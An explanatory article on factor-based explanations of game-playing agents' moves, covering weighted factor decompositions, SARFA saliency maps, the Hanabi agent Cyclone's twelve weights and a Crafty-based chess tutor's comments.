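# Explaining a game-playing agent's moves as changes in factors people understand

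## What it means to explain a move by factors

A factor explanation accounts for a game-playing program's move in terms the game's players already use. It lists a few named factors, such as king safety in chess, and gives how much the move changes each factor and how much each change counts. Most of the methods come from explainable reinforcement learning, a research field that tries to make trained decision-making programs understandable, although chess programmers were working on a similar idea by 2007.

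### Agents, policies and action values

Here, an agent is a program that chooses moves in a game. It chooses each move based on the game's current state, which is the information that describes the situation. In chess, the state includes where every piece stands, whose turn it is and a few details such as castling rights. Each move leads to a new state and sometimes a reward, which is a number (say, 1 for a win and 0 for a loss). Reinforcement learning trains the agent by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over the whole game. Training produces a policy, the rule by which the agent picks a move in each state.

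Many policies choose moves by their action values. The action value of a move, written Q(s, a) for move a in state s, is the agent's estimate of the total reward that will follow if it makes that move now and plays by its policy afterwards. Such a policy calculates Q for every legal move and plays the one with the highest value. Estimating Q is the hard part, and modern agents do it with a neural network, a mathematical function with so many adjustable numbers that nobody can simply read the reason for a move from them.

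Chess engines compute their scores differently. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) describes how Stockfish, the strongest of them, searches through possible continuations, scores the resulting positions with a neural network, and plays the move whose continuation scores best. The difference matters little for explanation, because Stockfish still gives each move a score and plays the one with the best score.

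### Why a bare number explains little

Suppose a program reports that one move is worth 0.39 more than another. *Automated Chess Tutor* (Sadikov, Možina and colleagues, 2007) discusses how to interpret a similar number, a chess evaluation of −0.39. The unit is conventionally a pawn, so players can understand −3 as the loss of a knight, but nobody is ever 0.39 pawns behind on an actual board. A student would learn more from hearing that the bishop pair and a safer king do not make up for two isolated pawns and a well-placed enemy knight.

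Stockfish now scales its scores so that 1.0 means a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong opponent, where it once meant an advantage of one pawn. People understand probabilities, but the score still doesn't show the reason for a move, because it is a total. A move that wins a pawn and a move that shuts a bishop out of play may both score 0.39, and the total doesn't distinguish between them.

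In *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, Lin, Lam and Fern (2020) start from the complaint that agents traditionally justify a preference by showing the two action values, which gives a person little insight. The agent has no better explanation to offer because, according to *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019), training gives some actions higher values without keeping the reasons.

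### The basic form

A factor explanation breaks the total up. For two moves a and b in state s, it has the form

Q(s, a) − Q(s, b) = w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂ + … + wₙΔₙ

where Δ₁ is the difference between the two moves in their effect on the first factor, w₁ is the weight of that factor, and so on through the list. Here is an invented case, in which a pawn sacrifice beats a quiet alternative by 0.39:

| Factor | Change, compared with the quiet move | Weight | Contribution |
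|---|---|---|---|
| Own pawns | −1 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| Pieces attacking the enemy king | +2 | 0.55 | +1.10 |
| Squares own pieces can reach | +7 | 0.07 | +0.49 |
| Doubled pawns | +1 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Total | | | +0.39 |

Unlike the bare 0.39, this explanation gives a player specific claims to dispute. For example, two attackers may not be worth more than a pawn here, or the opponent may be able to drive one of them off easily.

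Lin and colleagues call an explanation sound when the weighted changes add up exactly to the agent's preference, as they do in the table. The sum is then positive if and only if the agent prefers a to b, so a sound explanation works as a certificate of the preference. The factors must also mean something to a player, which soundness does not guarantee. For example, an explanation whose only factor is the reward itself, with a weight of 1, is sound but only repeats what the action value already gave.

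### Four choices every method must make

Somebody has to pick the factors. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (Kantack, 2021) describes Cyclone, an agent for the cooperative card game Hanabi. Intermediate players helped choose its factors. Lin and colleagues took theirs mostly from the variables and rewards that define each game, and Press and Golubev had language models propose theirs.

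An explanation also depends on how far ahead the method measures the change in factors. The sacrifice in the table gives up a pawn at once, while the attack may take ten moves to arrive. A method that measures the change after a single move, as Cyclone does, counts the lost pawn but misses the attack unless one of its factors represents attacking chances. Sadikov and colleagues' chess tutor measures the change at the end of the line of play that the engine predicts. Lin and colleagues' agents predict how much of each factor will accumulate over the rest of the game.

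A method also needs a rule for combining the changes. The simplest rule gives each factor a weight that stays the same in every position. This is often too crude, because an exposed king, for example, matters much more while the queens are on the board. A learned function can allow for this, but then a factor no longer has a single weight, and the method must work out new weights for each pair of moves. Press and Golubev rank factors instead of summing their changes. Their factors are motifs, statements about a position that are either true or false. They score each motif by multiplying how much more often it holds in winning positions than in losing ones by how well it separates the continuations of the two moves. The resulting ranking does not account for the size of the preference, so it is not sound in Lin and colleagues' sense.

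Finally, a change has to be measured against a baseline, which can be the position before the move or the position after a different move. Suppose White recaptures a piece with a pawn. Compared with the position beforehand, the move mainly wins back material. Compared with recapturing with a knight, it wins back the same material, and the difference is mostly in pawn structure and where the knight stands. Both accounts are correct, but they answer different questions. An answer to "why this move and not that one?" is called a contrastive explanation. Lin and colleagues use this form, as do Press and Golubev.

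### Built on factors, or explained afterwards

Cyclone chooses moves using action values computed only from its factors, so its list of weighted changes is the calculation itself. With an agent trained in the ordinary way, a researcher can still measure how two moves differ in king safety or mobility. But as Lin and colleagues point out, those differences alone do not explain the choice, because the agent may never have used those quantities. They therefore made the agent compute its action values from the factors, which must then be rich enough to support good play.

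Press and Golubev work from outside the engine. They make clear that their test measures how well a motif distinguishes favourable positions from unfavourable ones, and they do not claim that the motifs reproduce the engine's internal reasoning. An explanation made after the move can therefore teach a player something true about chess even if it is wrong about how the engine chose the move.

Explanations are usually called intrinsic if they come with the agent's design and post hoc if researchers add them after training. In *Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL)*, a review of 189 studies, Bekkemoen (2023) puts interpretable agents in a separate class and treats interpretability as passive and explainability as active. This distinction is useful here because someone still has to turn even a readable formula into an answer about a particular move.

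An explanation of one move (a local explanation) also differs from a description of the whole strategy (a global one). A factor-based agent with fixed weights provides both. The weights describe its strategy in every position. For example, an agent that gives 0.55 to each attacker and 1.00 to a pawn will, other things equal, give up a pawn for two attackers. The changes in the factors explain the particular move. If the weights vary from one comparison to the next, each explanation is only local, and a reader who generalises from even a hundred of them may misjudge the strategy.

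### Saliency maps and SARFA

The most common way to explain a single move is with a saliency map rather than factors. A saliency map is a heat map over the board or screen that marks the squares or pixels on which the choice depends. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, counts 32 works that use such maps, more than for any other way of explaining single actions. Many of the methods use perturbation, which means they remove or blur one part of the state, recompute the agent's outputs, and mark that part according to how much the outputs changed.

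*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) introduced a perturbation method called SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution) and applied it to chess, Go and three Atari games. SARFA removes one piece at a time in the board games and blurs a small patch of the picture in the Atari games.

Earlier methods marked irrelevant pieces as important. In one chess position, Stockfish plays a bishop to b6, where it traps Black's queen and rook and is protected by a white knight on a4. White's queen has no part in this tactic, but removing it changes every action value substantially, so a method that tracks the raw change marks the queen as important. A method that tracks changes across all moves also marks a black pawn on c6, because removing that pawn makes a different bishop move, to b4, more attractive.

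SARFA uses a softmax to convert action values into shares that sum to 1, with each move's share proportional to e raised to the power of its action value. It then measures Δp, the drop in the chosen move's share when a piece is removed. Removing the queen lowers the value of every move by about the same amount, so the shares hardly change and Δp stays small.

To deal with the pawn, SARFA sets the chosen move aside and computes shares among the remaining moves, before and after the removal. It measures the distance between the two sets of shares with the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and converts it into K = 1/(1 + D). K equals 1 when the other moves keep their relative standing and falls towards 0 as that standing changes. The saliency of the piece is the harmonic mean of the two quantities:

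S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

A harmonic mean is low if either input is low. In a made-up example, removing a piece cuts the chosen move's share by 0.6 and barely disturbs the other moves (D = 0.1, so K is about 0.91), which gives the piece a score of 0.72. If removing it made the same cut but greatly disturbed the other moves (D = 4, so K = 0.2), the score would be 0.30.

The maps do pick out pieces that strong players consider important. Puri and colleagues also gave fifteen chess puzzles to forty players rated between 1600 and 2000. The players solved 56.67% of the puzzles with no map and 72.41% with SARFA's maps. With maps from two older methods, they solved only 40.84% and 24.60%, which is worse than with no map. Puri and colleagues describe the maps behind the lowest figure as marginally better than no map, but their own results contradict this. The study shows that SARFA's maps make good hints,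 but it does not measure whether the players understood why the engine chose its move.

In another of Puri and colleagues' examples, Stockfish gives up its queen by capturing on h7, and the map highlights the queen, a rook and a bishop. Their commentary explains that Black's king must recapture, and the rook then moves to h5 with checkmate because the bishop guards the escape square g6. The map only highlights squares, so a reader who cannot already see the mate will not learn from it what the bishop is for. A factor explanation such as "pressure on the enemy king rises by 2" has the opposite gap, because it describes an effect of the move without identifying the rook.

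Because SARFA works by removing pieces, it cannot mark an empty square or an open file, though these often matter a great deal to a chess move. It also removes pieces one at a time, so it misses how they depend on one another. Saliency maps in general use only the current state, as *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out, and leave out the agent's plan or goal.

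People tend to supply the reason that a saliency map leaves out. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) tested a popular reading of how agents play Breakout, an Atari game in which the player bounces a ball to knock bricks out of a wall. The reading was that agents learn to aim at a tunnel through the bricks, and a bright patch around the tunnel on a saliency map seems to confirm it. When they mirrored the wall so that the tunnel lay on the other side, the pattern of saliency did not carry over. They also collected 46 claims about agents from 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence, and found additional or more direct experimental evidence for only three. They did not test SARFA, but its maps need the same kind of interpretation. They concluded that saliency maps are good for finding hypotheses. For example, one map revealed that an agent playing Ms. Pac-Man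 was not attending to the ghosts.

*Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP* (Spinnato, 2025) presents a method that falls between saliency maps and factors. It gives each piece a signed contribution to White's estimated chance of winning, and the contributions add up to the engine's evaluation. They show both direction and size, but they explain the value of a position rather than the choice of a move. The method also assigns them to pieces rather than to factors. In one position, a white rook contributes 0.56 for White and a black rook only 0.32 for Black. Spinnato infers from the board that the black rook counts for less because pawns hem it in. An explanation that used a factor such as rook mobility would have included that reason.

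### Where factor explanations sit in the field

Saulières sorts more than 250 papers by what they explain (a policy, a sequence of moves or a single action) and how they explain it. Explanations of single actions divide into feature importance, with 54 works, and expected outcomes, with 31. Feature-importance methods, such as SARFA, identify what in the present state led to the choice. Expected-outcome methods describe what the move will bring about. Lin and colleagues' method is one of these, and is close to reward decomposition, which splits the reward into understandable types and gives a separate action value for each.

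Some factor methods are harder to classify. Saulières classes a method as policy explanation when its main product is a readable policy, even if explanations of single moves follow from that policy. An agent like Cyclone, which chooses moves by one weighted sum alone, would also qualify as policy explanation under this criterion.

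## How the Hanabi agent Cyclone scores a move by its effect on twelve factors

Cyclone picks each move in Hanabi by adding up the move's effects on twelve factors. Nicholas Kantack built it in 2021 at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) for a staff contest to write the program that would play best with human strangers. Almost the whole strategy fits in a table of twelve numbers, so a reader can often work out by hand why Cyclone picks one move over another.

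### The rules of Hanabi

The Hanabi deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2, 3 and 4, and one 5. The players work as a team to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5. This is difficult because they hold their cards facing outwards, so each player sees their partner's hand but not their own. Cyclone plays the two-player game, in which each player holds five cards.

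Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *The Hanabi Challenge*, proposed the game as a test for AI research. Under the rules they set out, a player has three options on each turn:

- Play a card. If it is the next card its stack needs, it scores a point. Otherwise the team loses the card and one of its three lives. Kantack calls a lost life a strike.
- Discard a card, which earns the team an information token. The team starts with eight tokens and cannot hold more.
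- Give a clue, which costs a token. The player names a colour or a rank and points out every card in the partner's hand that matches it.

The game ends when the team completes all five stacks or loses its third life. It also ends when the deck runs out and each player has taken one more turn.

Bard and colleagues calculate that the limited supply of tokens lets a team give at most 29 clues in a game, too few to identify the colour and rank of every card it needs to play. Players therefore infer a partner's intentions from clues. If a partner uses a token to point out one red card, most players will guess that they can play it now, even if they don't know its rank.

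A perfect game scores 25. Under the published rules, a team that loses its third life scores zero, but Bard and colleagues note that much of the earlier research lets the team keep its points. Both conventions are still in use. *The Convention Gap* (2026), a study of cooperation between people and AI in Hanabi, records both scores for its games between AI systems. The choice can greatly change an average score, since a team that loses its third life after correctly playing 18 cards scores either 0 or 18. Kantack does not state which convention Cyclone's scores follow.

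### From factors to a move

Cyclone compares at most 20 moves on its turn. It can play or discard any of its five cards, or give a clue about any of the five colours or five ranks. For each move it computes a vector h of twelve numbers, one per factor. Eleven are probabilities. For example, the entry for "playing a playable card" is the probability that the move will add a card to a stack. The other entry is the number of information tokens the team holds if the move is a clue, and zero if it isn't.

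A vector w holds the twelve weights, which stay the same throughout the game. The value of a move is the inner product of h and w, which means that Cyclone multiplies each entry in h by its weight and adds up the results:

value = h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + … + h₁₂w₁₂

Cyclone then plays the legal move with the highest value. Kantack, Cohen and colleagues (2021) explain in *Instructive artificial intelligence (AI) for human training, assistance, and explainability*, a companion paper to Kantack's own, that the vector h contains the information about the game and the vector w is the strategy. If two versions of Cyclone are given the same cards and choose different moves, the difference must come from w.

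The difference between two moves' values is the weighted sum of the differences in their factors, as in the pawn-sacrifice table. An explanation that lists every term is therefore sound in Lin and colleagues' sense.

The result, which Kantack calls an expected value, is not a forecast of the final score. Doubling every weight would double every value without changing any of Cyclone's choices, so a weight is meaningful only relative to the other weights.

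Cyclone scores only a move's immediate effects, so the weights have to account for any later benefit. For instance, a clue earns no points when a player gives it, so Cyclone would never give one unless some factor rewarded clues or the plays they make likely.

### The twelve factors and their weights

Four terms in the names of the factors need defining:

- A card is playable if it can go on its stack now.
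- A card is endangered if nobody has played it yet and only one copy is left. Every 5 is endangered from the start.
- A card is unneeded if the team can no longer play it, for example because another copy is already on the stack.
- A clue singles out a card if it gives the partner new information about that card alone. "These are your two red cards" singles out a card if the partner already knew that the other one was red.

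Kantack trained three versions of Cyclone that use the same twelve factors but weight them differently. He fitted the human-like version to a record of his own decisions. He tuned the self-play version to score well with a copy of itself, and the human-complementary version to score well with the human-like one.

| Factor | Human-like | Self-play | Human-complementary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playing a playable card | 1 | 11 | ∞ |
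| Playing an unplayable card, with fewer than two strikes | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Playing an unplayable card, with two strikes | 3 | 3 | ∞ |
| Partner playing a playable card | 1.5 | 2 | 10 |
| Partner playing an unplayable card | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Discarding a non-endangered card | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.55 |
| Discarding an unneeded card | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| Playing a singled-out card | 3 | 5 | 1.5 |
| Discarding a singled-out card | −0.5 | −3 | −2 |
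| Giving a clue that singles out a playable card | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Giving a clue that singles out an unplayable card | 0 | −4 or 4 | −5 |
| Giving a clue, per information token held | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 |

All three versions give −1 to a misplay with fewer than two strikes, so that penalty can serve as a unit for comparing the columns. A successful play gains eleven times what such a misplay loses in the self-play version, and the same amount in the human-like version.

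Kantack split misplays into two rows because each factor's weight is fixed, and a third strike ends the game while earlier ones do not. Discards have no such penalty row. If Cyclone throws away the last copy of a card the team still needs, the discard earns nothing, unless the partner had singled the card out.

### A worked example: play or discard?

Suppose Cyclone holds a card that has probability p of being playable and zero probability of being endangered. The team has fewer than two strikes, and only the weights for a successful play, a misplay and a non-endangered discard matter.

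The human-like version scores playing the card at p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, and discarding it at 0.1, so it plays the card when p is greater than 0.55.

The self-play version values the play at 11p − (1 − p), or 12p − 1, and the discard at 0.8, so it plays when p exceeds 0.15.

Between those two thresholds, the versions make opposite choices with the same card. Here is the comparison at p = 0.4:

| Factor | Change, play compared with discard | Human-like contribution | Self-play contribution |
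|---|---|---|---|
| Playing a playable card | +0.4 | +0.40 | +4.40 |
| Playing an unplayable card | +0.6 | −0.60 | −0.60 |
| Discarding a non-endangered card | −1 | −0.10 | −0.80 |
| Total | | −0.30 | +3.00 |

The human-like version discards and the self-play version plays. Both estimate a 40% chance of success, so a player who disagrees with the self-play version's decision to take that risk can look directly at the weight of 11.

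The table also shows that omitting a factor to save space can make an explanation support the wrong move. Kantack introduces the method with a simplified agent that has two factors, one for playing a playable card (weight 1) and one for discarding a non-endangered card (weight 0.1). If a card is 50% likely to be playable, this agent plays it, because playing scores 0.5 and discarding scores 0.1. Adding the human-like version's weight for misplays lowers the score for playing to 0, so the agent discards instead.

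Conventions can outweigh all of this, including the agent's own count of the cards. If the partner's clue has singled out the card, the human-like version adds 3 to the value of playing it and subtracts 0.5 from the value of discarding it. The play is then worth 2p + 2 and the discard −0.4, so this version scores playing the card above discarding it however small p is.

### How Cyclone models its partner

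Two of the factors concern the partner's next move, so Cyclone needs a way to predict it. Kantack's model assumes that the partner will play a card with a probability equal to the chance, from the partner's point of view, that the card is playable:

P(partner plays card i) = (unseen playable cards that match the clues for card i) / (all unseen cards that match the clues for card i)

At the start of the game, the 1s are the only playable cards. They make up 15 of the 50 cards, so a card the partner knows nothing about has a probability of roughly 0.3 of being playable. If Cyclone tells the partner that the card is a 1, the probability becomes 1.

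Suppose that in this opening position the partner holds only one 1, so the clue singles it out. Counting that card alone, the human-like version scores the clue at 8.5, made up of 3 for singling out a playable card, 1.5 for the partner's expected play, and 4 for the eight tokens in hand. Playing one of its own cards blind has a 14 in 45 chance of success, because Cyclone can see five cards and one of them is a 1. The human-like version scores that play at −0.38. The self-play version scores the clue at 4 and the blind play at 2.73, so it also chooses the clue, but by a smaller margin.

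The model gives impossible results if taken literally. It sets the partner's chance of discarding a card equal to the chance that the card is not endangered. A known 1 at the start of the game is certainly playable and certainly not endangered, so the model gives the partner a 100% chance of playing it and a 100% chance of discarding it. Kantack acknowledges that these numbers aren't true probabilities, and expects training to compensate by adjusting the weights. That is reasonable for choosing moves, but it makes the weights harder to interpret. For example, the weight of 1.5 for a partner's play reflects both how much the play is worth and how far the model overstates its likelihood.

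The model also leaves out the singling-out convention. Cyclone gives weight to the convention in its own moves but does not try to predict whether the partner will follow it. It estimates the partner's next play only by counting cards.

### How Kantack found the weights

Kantack started with weights based on the best guesses of intermediate players and improved them through a series of experiments. Each experiment tried every combination of lowering, keeping or raising four of the twelve weights, which makes 3⁴ = 81 weight vectors. For the self-play version, Cyclone played 200 games with a copy of itself for each vector. The vector with the highest average score became the starting point for the next experiment, and the process stopped when no change to the starting point improved the score.

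One such experiment takes 16,200 games. Trying all twelve weights together at three levels each would take 531,441 vectors and more than 100 million games, so varying four at a time made sense. But the search can miss an improvement that depends on changing five or more weights together.

For the human-like version, Kantack recorded 376 decisions he had made while playing Hanabi and, instead of optimizing for score, looked for the weights that would most often lead Cyclone to the same move. With the best weights, Cyclone matched his move in 64.2% of the decisions (about 241), although he had used these same decisions to choose the weights. The best weights differed considerably from the initial guesses, which were also meant to describe how people play.

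In a 2022 news article about the project, Johns Hopkins APL reported a database of 500 moves and an accuracy of 70%, but both 2021 papers give 376 decisions and an accuracy of 64.2%.

Kantack produced the human-complementary version by running the same kind of experiment with the human-like version as the partner. According to the laboratory's article, Cyclone played just over 500,000 games with copies of Kantack's "virtual self". At 200 games per vector, that would be about 31 experiments.

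The weights suggest how this version adapted to its partner. Its weights for the two kinds of discard are 0.55 and 1, compared with 0.1 and 0.25 in the human-like version. Kantack's interpretation is that Cyclone discards more often so that the human can discard less, because Cyclone is the better judge of what to throw away. Its weight for the partner playing a playable card is also higher, at 10 instead of 1.5. It relies less on clues than the self-play version does, with a weight of 1.5 instead of 5 for playing a card that the partner has singled out. This suits a partner whose own weight for singling out an unplayable card is 0, because that partner's scoring doesn't discourage misleading clues.

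These interpretations are plausible and are the kind of insight readable weights are supposed to provide, but they come from the table alone. Kantack does not report how often each version discarded in actual games, which would directly test the idea that Cyclone discards so that its partner doesn't have to.

### The contest

The laboratory's contest, called the Learning to Read Minds Challenge, had seven entrants. Its staff wrote four of them, including Cyclone, and the other three were existing agents:

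- Rainbow is a neural network that learned Hanabi by playing with copies of itself.
- Fireflower is a hand-written program that follows human-style conventions. Unlike Cyclone, it looks ahead to its partner's likely response before choosing a move.
- The off-belief agent is a version of a neural network called the Simplified Action Decoder. Its training method, off-belief learning, uses no human data and aims to produce agents that can cooperate with unfamiliar partners.

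Agents trained with their own copies have trouble with unfamiliar partners, because the copies develop private conventions. A clue about red might come to mean "discard your oldest card", which other partners wouldn't understand. *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) lists one learned agent that averages 22.7 points with itself and 1.0 with other agents.

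Twenty-one people each played two games with every agent. The organisers hid the agents' names from them, and the agents kept no memory between games. The human-complementary version of Cyclone won with an average score of 16.5, about 4 points more than the off-belief agent.

The number of games is uncertain. Two games with each of 21 people would make 42 per agent, but Kantack also reports at least 49 games for each agent whose results he plots, and the laboratory mentions 40 in its article. The averages are rough whichever count is right. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested an agent with 56 people, and its average score had a standard error of 1.28 points. A lead of 4 points is probably not due to chance if Cyclone's scores vary by a similar amount, but a lead of 1 point could easily be.

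Kantack claims that Cyclone's average of 16.5 was the highest any agent had achieved with people. The best earlier figure in Siu and colleagues' table is 15.8, for a learned agent called Other-Play, and two rule-based agents scored about 15. Siu and colleagues warn that these figures come from studies with different conditions. Hu and colleagues add that teams in the Other-Play test kept their points after a third strike, and that scores depend heavily on which people play. Cyclone's win over the other six entrants is better evidence, because all seven agents played with the same 21 people. People's opinions of their partners do not always follow the score, since Siu and colleagues' participants preferred a rule-based agent to Other-Play even though the two scored about the same.

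Later agents learned from far more human play. Hu and colleagues trained theirs on about 235,000 games from an online platform, and it averaged 17.18 with its 56 testers, even though games that ended on a third strike scored zero. Expert human players averaged only 14.54 with the same testers, so playing with strangers is hard for people too. The laboratory's article describes later work by the Cyclone team with the moves of 10,000 players. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) still called cooperation with unfamiliar partners in Hanabi, especially human ones, an unsolved problem. They trained stand-ins for human players on more than 100,000 games so that researchers could test agents without recruiting people.

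### Scores for different pairings

During development, Kantack also paired the versions of Cyclone with one another and with people. Paired with a copy of itself, the self-play version averaged 20.6 and the human-complementary version 20.1. Bard and colleagues report 20.64 for two copies of Rainbow, a neural network, although the scoring conventions may differ. With twelve weights, Cyclone apparently matched Rainbow at playing with itself, but it scored below the best agents, one of which averages 24.61 according to Dizdarević and colleagues.

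When Kantack paired the human-complementary version with the self-play version, the team averaged 20.8, slightly more than either version averaged with a copy of itself. He presents this as evidence that complementary partners can outperform identical ones. But he reports a 95% error margin of ±0.3 points for the averages, so the difference between 20.8 and 20.6 is weak support.

The evidence from games with people is weaker still. Only two people took part, and Kantack and colleagues describe them as very experienced and advise great caution in generalising from their scores. Pairs of humans averaged 17, while a human with the human-complementary version averaged more than 20.1, so Kantack suggests that Cyclone may be a better partner than a person. The plot by Kantack and colleagues also shows people scoring the same with the self-play version, although only the human-complementary version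 had trained with a model of a human.

The contest supports that caution. The human-complementary version averaged 16.5 with 21 people, more than 3.6 points lower than with two. The human average is just as unstable, so whether Cyclone is a better partner than a human depends heavily on which humans it is compared with. People averaged 15.88 in the games that Hu and colleagues used for training, and 23.37 in the two-player games that Dizdarević and colleagues released from hanab.live, a site popular with serious players.

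### What the weights hide

A player who had only the table of weights would misunderstand some of Cyclone's moves. The clearest case is the factor "discarding an unneeded card". Kantack and colleagues define an unneeded card as one that can no longer be played, for whatever reason, but the program also counts some playable cards as unneeded. Kantack's own paper explains this rule, which he calls "giving up" on a card.

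The rule uses the card's deficit, which is its rank minus the highest rank already on its stack. If the green stack has reached 2, a green 4 has a deficit of 2. Cyclone treats a card as unneeded once its deficit exceeds a limit that falls as the deck shrinks. When 40 cards remain in the deck, the limit is 5.5, so no card exceeds it, because the largest possible deficit is 5. When 29 remain, Cyclone starts to give up on the 5 of any colour whose 1 nobody has played. The curve that sets the limit came from training for the highest average score. Giving up on a card can help the score because a card that will probably never be played takes up space in the hand.

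Suppose that 29 cards remain, nobody has played a green card, and Cyclone knows that it holds the green 5. The card is endangered, so discarding it earns only the weight for unneeded cards, which is 0.25 in the human-like version and 1 in the human-complementary version. Discarding a spare copy of a card that the team still needs earns 0.1 and 0.55 respectively. Both versions would therefore discard the 5 first. The explanation would be that the card is unneeded, although the team could still complete the green stack. To dispute the move, a player would have to dispute the curve, which is not shown in the weights. The self-play version would discard the spare copy first, because that earns 0.8 and discarding the 5 earns 0.

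The weight for a misplay with two strikes is also strange. Such a misplay ends the game and, under the published rules, wipes out the team's score. Kantack describes negative weights as penalties, yet this weight is positive in all three versions. In the human-like version, playing a card with two strikes is worth p + 3(1 − p), or 3 − 2p, where p is the probability that the card is playable. This gives a higher value to a card that will certainly end the game (3) than to one that is certainly playable (1). The self-play version does give playable cards a higher value, 3 + 8p, but even an unplayable card is worth 3, far more than the 0.8 for a safe discard. Both papers print these weights without comment.

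The human-complementary version, which won the contest, has an infinite weight for playing a playable card. Taken literally, this would give infinite value to playing any card with the slightest chance of being playable, so Cyclone would play unknown cards from its first turn and usually strike out within a few turns. But this version averages 20.1 when paired with a copy of itself, so the program must handle the weight differently, and neither paper explains how. Readers therefore can't calculate from the table how likely a card must be to succeed before this version will play it, though they can for the other two versions.

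Finally, the self-play version's weight for giving a clue that singles out an unplayable card is −4 in Kantack's paper but 4 in the paper by Kantack and colleagues. A weight of −4 would make the agent avoid such clues, while 4 would make it prefer them to clues that single out a playable card, which have a weight of only 2. Kantack mentions that the human-like version has a "much smaller penalty" for these clues, which fits a weight of −4 in the self-play version, but he could equally be comparing that penalty with the −5 in the human-complementary version.

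## How a chess tutor reads the changes off the end of a searched line

Cyclone scores only a move's immediate effects. The Automated Chess Tutor, which Sadikov and colleagues presented in 2006 and published in 2007, examines the position at the end of the line of play that an engine predicts. It runs on Crafty, a strong free engine by Robert Hyatt. Crafty scores a position by adding up named features such as pawn structure and king safety. The tutor turns changes in those features into written comments.

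### Earlier annotation programs

The computer scientist Donald Michie was probably the first to propose research on automatic chess commentary, around 1980. The journal of the International Computer Chess Association later held an annual competition for the best annotation program. In Sadikov and colleagues' account, no winner combined good chess with good prose. Chessmaster 4000, which won the award for 1993, commented on almost every move, but mostly in very simple terms. Innovation, an amateur program, won the next year as the only entrant. Its comments were interesting, but its engine was relatively weak. Fritz, which won the later awards, had a strong engine and chose well when to comment and which lines to show, but it wrote little prose and explained only tactics.

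In the mid-1990s, two of the competition's judges predicted that annotation programs would be very useful to players of every strength by the end of the century if progress continued at the same rate. Progress did not continue at that rate. Guid (2010), in *Search and Knowledge for Human and Machine Problem Solving*, a dissertation that reworks the tutor, notes that the competition had received no entries since Fritz in 1998.

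Other researchers wrote programs that explained simple endgames. One, by Herbeck and Barth, followed the engine's best line until it reached a position covered by a hand-written rule, such as "White wins because the white pawn promotes first with check", and gave that rule as the explanation. This worked for endings with up to four pieces, but no such exact rules exist for middlegames.

Fritz also had a beginner's feature that commented on each move as the user replayed a game. ChessBase's *Position tutor* (2006) gives examples such as "White has a new isolated pawn: a2" and "Black has a slightly cramped position". These comments name factors but don't show whether the isolated pawn or the cramped position matters more.

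Sadikov and colleagues wanted comments to explain a score like −0.39 in strategic terms. They could use Crafty for this because its score was already a weighted sum of features that players could recognise.

### From a searched line to a comment

The tutor explains a move in four steps:

1. Crafty searches from the move and returns its principal variation, the sequence of best moves that it expects from both players.
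2. The tutor takes Crafty's evaluation of the position before the move and of the position at the end of that sequence, keeping the value of each feature separate.
3. It subtracts the first set of values from the second. The result is the vector of differences.
4. It turns each difference into a phrase.

If vᵢ is the value of feature i, with its weight already included, then the change in that feature is

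dᵢ = vᵢ(end of line) − vᵢ(start)

Crafty measures these values in hundredths of a pawn. A positive change favours White and a negative one favours Black.

The end of the line is a sensible place to look because an engine of this kind gives a move the score of the position at the end of its predicted line, so the features of that position determine the move's score. If the tutor listed every difference, the differences would add up exactly to the change in Crafty's evaluation between the two positions.

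The same subtraction shows both strengths gained and weaknesses removed. If White's knights become more central, the tutor comments that the move aims to centralize the knight. If Black loses the advantage of having two bishops, it comments that the move aims to eliminate Black's bishop pair.

The positions at the start and end of the line must both be quiet, with no exchange of pieces under way. Suppose a line stops just after White captures a knight and just before Black takes a white knight in return. Crafty's features would show White ahead by the value of three pawns, although Black's next move will erase that lead. Starting the line in the middle of an exchange would distort the differences between the two positions in the same way.

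### A worked example: Kasparov against Shirov

In a 1994 game in Horgen, Garry Kasparov moved a rook to b4, attacking Alexei Shirov's unprotected bishop on b7. Shirov replied by moving a knight to c5 (16...Nc5). Crafty scored that move at +0.43, slightly worse for Black, and rated the rook move 16...Ra7 better for Black, at −0.01. In the line it calculated, both players castle, Black exchanges a bishop for White's strong knight on d5, and Black's other bishop ends up on g5.

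Sadikov and colleagues give the differences for this line:

| Feature | Change |
|---|---|
| King tropism (how close each side's pieces are to the enemy king) | −51 |
| Pawn structure | −27 |
| White knight outposts | −15 |
| White back rank | −12 |
| White knight centralization | −6 |
| Black bishop pair | +20 |
| Black back rank | +12 |
| Black bishops and pawns on the same colour | +12 |
| White bishop mobility | +12 |
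| White bishop position | +10 |
| Black bishop mobility | +6 |
| Total | −39 |

The changes in White's favour add up to 72 hundredths of a pawn and those in Black's favour to 111, so the line moves the evaluation 0.39 pawns towards Black. Sadikov and colleagues' opening puzzle has the same 0.39 by coincidence.

The table shows how the position changes after 16...Ra7, but not why Crafty rates that move 0.44 higher than Shirov's. Explaining that would require a second table for 16...Nc5 and a comparison of the two. Sadikov and colleagues planned such comparisons but described them as highly experimental.

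The choice of baseline also hides the most obvious reason for the move, which is that the rook on a7 protects the attacked bishop. Black has the same amount of material at the start and end of the line, so the differences don't show that the move saved a piece. A comparison with a move that ignored the attack would show this.

### How the rules rewrite the comment

The tutor's raw comment lists all eleven changes. Black first reads that the move aims to "improve king tropism", a term used by Crafty rather than by chess players. The tutor then edits this list using about 25 hand-written rules. Two of the developers, both strong players rated above 2300, supplied the chess knowledge and set the numerical thresholds.

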